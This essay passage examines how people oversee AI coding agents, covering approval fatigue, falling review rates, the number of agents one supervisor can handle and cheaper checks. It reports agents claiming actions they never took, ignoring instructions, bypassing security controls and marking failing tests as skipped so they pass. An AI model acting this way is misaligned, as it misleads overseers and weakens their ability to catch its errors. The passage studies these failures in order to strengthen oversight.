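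Trust has a similar effect. A programmer finds something wrong in nearly every second piece when half are faulty, but if only 2% are faulty, someone who approves everything unread is right 98% of the time. At ten minutes per piece, a perfect reviewer would then read for more than eight hours for each error found. Skimming is sensible in that case unless the errors are serious, but the errors in reliable work may be the complex ones that METR expects.

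People tend to watch a system less closely when it is usually reliable, which researchers call automation complacency. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects decades of research on this tendency to today's agents. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, and automation bias, in which people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In one study it cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

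Their larger claim is that overseeing machines makes people worse at it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. A programmer who hasn't written a billing system for two years may no longer recognise a bad one. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train models on users' approvals. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed work, training could produce more of it and make errors harder to spot.

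One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent carries out a long plan while its user tries to keep up. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because a tired reader may not study them and wrong ones can mislead. The reply is reasonable, but the paper argues a position and doesn't estimate how much more people miss over time when they supervise agents. Much of the research it relies on concerns earlier automation or answers from chatbots.

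A firm could measure its own miss rate by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. A precise estimate requires many planted errors. If the programmer misses 5 of 50, the estimate is 10%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. To be confident of the 1.3% miss rate needed for a 90% chance of a correct billing system, the programmer would have to catch about 230 planted errors in a row. The firm would also have to remove all the planted errors afterwards.

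### Twice the output and half the comments

The best evidence on what happens when agents produce more than people can read comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had asked them to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they join the shared code. The average active developer opened 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

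The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have spread a fixed amount of attention over more work, although they may still have carefully read the changes they approved without comment.

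Other companies show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. The second group probably includes some AI-written code without such traces.

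He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, even as the share with human comments halved. This is evidence against predictions that thinner review would let many more bad changes through, since we might then expect developers to reverse more of them. Perhaps automated reviewers caught the errors, or people mainly skipped reviewing safe changes. Developers may also have checked their agents' work before opening a pull request, and the review data would not include that time.

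But reversals capture only some missed errors, because someone has to discover the error, trace it to a particular change, and undo that change instead of patching it. If the firm's new system billed people twice, the programmer would probably correct the calculation and keep the rest of the system. An error that nobody had found by the end of the study would not be counted either.

He and colleagues therefore also looked for bug fixes. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that they were mostly busier. This comparison omits fixes made by colleagues or after the first week. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times as developers adopted AI, compared with 1.8 times for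 all pull requests, but the data can't show whether the extra fixes repaired old errors or new ones.

The study makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate rise in the miss rate, and even that would noticeably shorten a pair's horizon. The study also didn't measure defects in use, outages, or how hard the code will be to maintain.

### The failures that people expect to miss

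The average miss rate can also look acceptable when reviewers miss many of the serious errors. Suppose an agent makes 90 minor errors and 10 serious ones, and the reviewer misses five of each. The overall miss rate is 10%, but the reviewer misses half the serious errors.

Users' judgments suggest that something like this may happen. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of agents carrying out a task in ways the user hadn't wanted. They excluded cases in which the agent lacked the ability to do the task. The most common complaints were that the agent kept running without making progress (15.4%), ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%), departed from the agreed plan (11.5%), or reported actions it had never taken (10.3%). One agent reported that it had updated 15 files, but the user later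 discovered that it had missed one.

People post about what annoys them, so these shares don't show how often each failure happens. The researchers therefore gave 73 experienced users short scenarios covering 23 kinds of failure. The kinds that users rated most severe, including bypassing security controls and taking consequential steps without asking, were also the ones they expected to be hardest to notice (rank correlation −0.61). Users rated descriptions of failures, so the results don't show whether people catch them in practice. Users may also judge a failure more severe partly because it is hard to notice.

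Experience seemed to help a little. On a five-point scale, people who had encountered a kind of failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than people who had only thought it plausible. They also rated it less serious. One participant had thrown away an agent's changes and redone the fix by hand, yet rated the failure only slightly serious and expected to delegate again. Satisfaction ratings may therefore leave out much of the time people spend on repairs.

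People's memories of failures are also unreliable. Only about half of the participants described a specific failure that fitted the definition when asked to recall one without prompting. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 people who later read a scenario about it said they had experienced it. Recording failures as they happen would give a firm a better picture of where its supervision time goes.

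### One person, several agents

A person can reduce waiting time by supervising other agents while one works. Roboticists including Olsen, Goodrich and Jacob Crandall worked out how many robots one operator can manage. This number, the fan-out, depends on the two quantities behind robot attention demand, neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT):

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{NT} + \text{IT}}{\text{IT}}$$

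Fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise at once, is one divided by the attention demand, the fraction of the person's time that each agent needs. If a programmer can leave each agent for 50 minutes and then needs ten minutes to check its work, the fan-out is six. If the programmer also needs five minutes to remember what that agent was doing, interaction time rises to 15 minutes and the fan-out falls to 4.3.

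Neglect time is harder to determine for an agent than for a robot that visibly stops at a wall. An agent's errors often give no visible sign, so the programmer has to choose a neglect time based on the agent's expected error rate.

The formula also assumes that each agent needs attention just as the person becomes free. In practice, two agents may finish together while a third needs another hour. The table shows the results when neglect times vary randomly around an average of 50 minutes and interaction times around an average of 10, and an agent that needs attention stops work until the programmer gets to it.

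| Agents | Share of programmer's time spent supervising | Average wait for the programmer | Agents at work on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 2 minutes | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 6 minutes | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 14 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 26 minutes | 4.6 |
| 12 | almost 100% | 60 minutes | 5.0 |

With six agents, an average of four are at work, because some have to queue for the programmer's attention. The fan-out formula, which leaves out queues, gives five at work while the programmer checks the sixth. Agents added beyond six mostly wait. The average number at work can't exceed five, the ratio of neglect time to interaction time, however many agents the programmer starts.

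A programmer with a queue is also tempted to hurry. Five-minute checks would raise the fan-out from six to eleven, but halving the reading time could also triple the miss rate, as in the earlier example. The company that He and colleagues studied had both problems. The slowest tenth of changes that received a human review with comments took at least 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 before the volume grew, although a much smaller share of changes got such a review by then.

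OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August 2026 counts running time in eight-hour days, so it equals 24.8 hours. A researcher who left a single agent running day and night would reach almost the same total, so the figure's closeness to the row for four agents doesn't show that researchers ran several agents at once. The figure is also an average over a whole research organisation with very uneven use. The median researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

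With 3.1 hours of agent time for each hour of human labour, people could have spent at most 19 minutes supervising per agent-hour, even if they did nothing else. They also had their own work to do, so the true figure was lower. Total agent running time did not exceed human labour until June, so supervision per agent-hour had fallen since the start of the year, unless people were then spending less than a third of their time on agents.

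Running more agents at once may save more time. Among METR's seven staff members, the one with the highest time saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. This is a correlation in a small group, and the extra agents may have done less valuable work. Running several agents also makes the benefit harder to measure, because a developer who moves between tasks can't easily say how long each one took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives this as one reason its trial design had become unreliable.

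### Making each check cheaper

Automatic tests are the simplest way for a firm to lower interaction time without having people read faster. Suppose half of an agent's two-hour pieces are faulty and a test catches half of those. The programmer then reads 75 of every 100 pieces instead of all of them. If the programmer misses 10% of the faulty pieces they read, and the faults that pass the test are no harder to spot than the others, two or three faulty pieces get through instead of five. That would raise the pair's horizon with a two-hour agent from 14.5 hours to about 28.

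Tests help only if the agent doesn't alter them. One Reddit user in the study by Mittal and colleagues asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped instead. The programmer should therefore write the important tests, or at least read every change to them.

Short summaries save reading time, but they can repeat the agent's mistakes or include work it never did. Mittal and colleagues recommend that software show evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short replays, and organise an agent's actions by goal instead of listing them in order. For the billing job, a table with 20 customers' old and new bills side by side would be more useful than a written statement that the totals match. The table should include customers with two accounts, and it would take perhaps two minutes to read.

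When an agent's actions can be undone, fewer checks have to happen immediately. Suppose an agent asks a programmer for 100 approvals, and only three are for actions it can't undo. At 20 seconds each, approving them all takes 33 minutes, and the programmer may have stopped reading by the time an important one arrives. If the agent instead works on a copy of the database and asks only about those three, the programmer can spend five minutes on each and still save 18 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend reserving approvals for decisions that need human judgment, and reviewing related changes together once the agent has finished a logical unit of work.

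Catching a wrong assumption takes the least effort before the agent has built anything on it. One participant in the study by Mittal and colleagues now tells the agent not to write code until they have agreed on the scope, and limits the time and number of attempts. A one-page plan for the billing job could state that dates are day first, that closed accounts stay, and that each customer gets one bill. The programmer might read the plan in five minutes, whereas finding the misread dates in the finished system could take an afternoon.

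Plans also take attention to review. Another user spent a long time on one because the agent kept proposing unnecessary parts, including a new email service when one already existed. Agents sometimes depart from a plan after someone has approved it, so the programmer should write it as statements that can be checked against the result. For example, "Each customer gets one bill" is easier to test on the finished system than "Handle duplicate accounts carefully."
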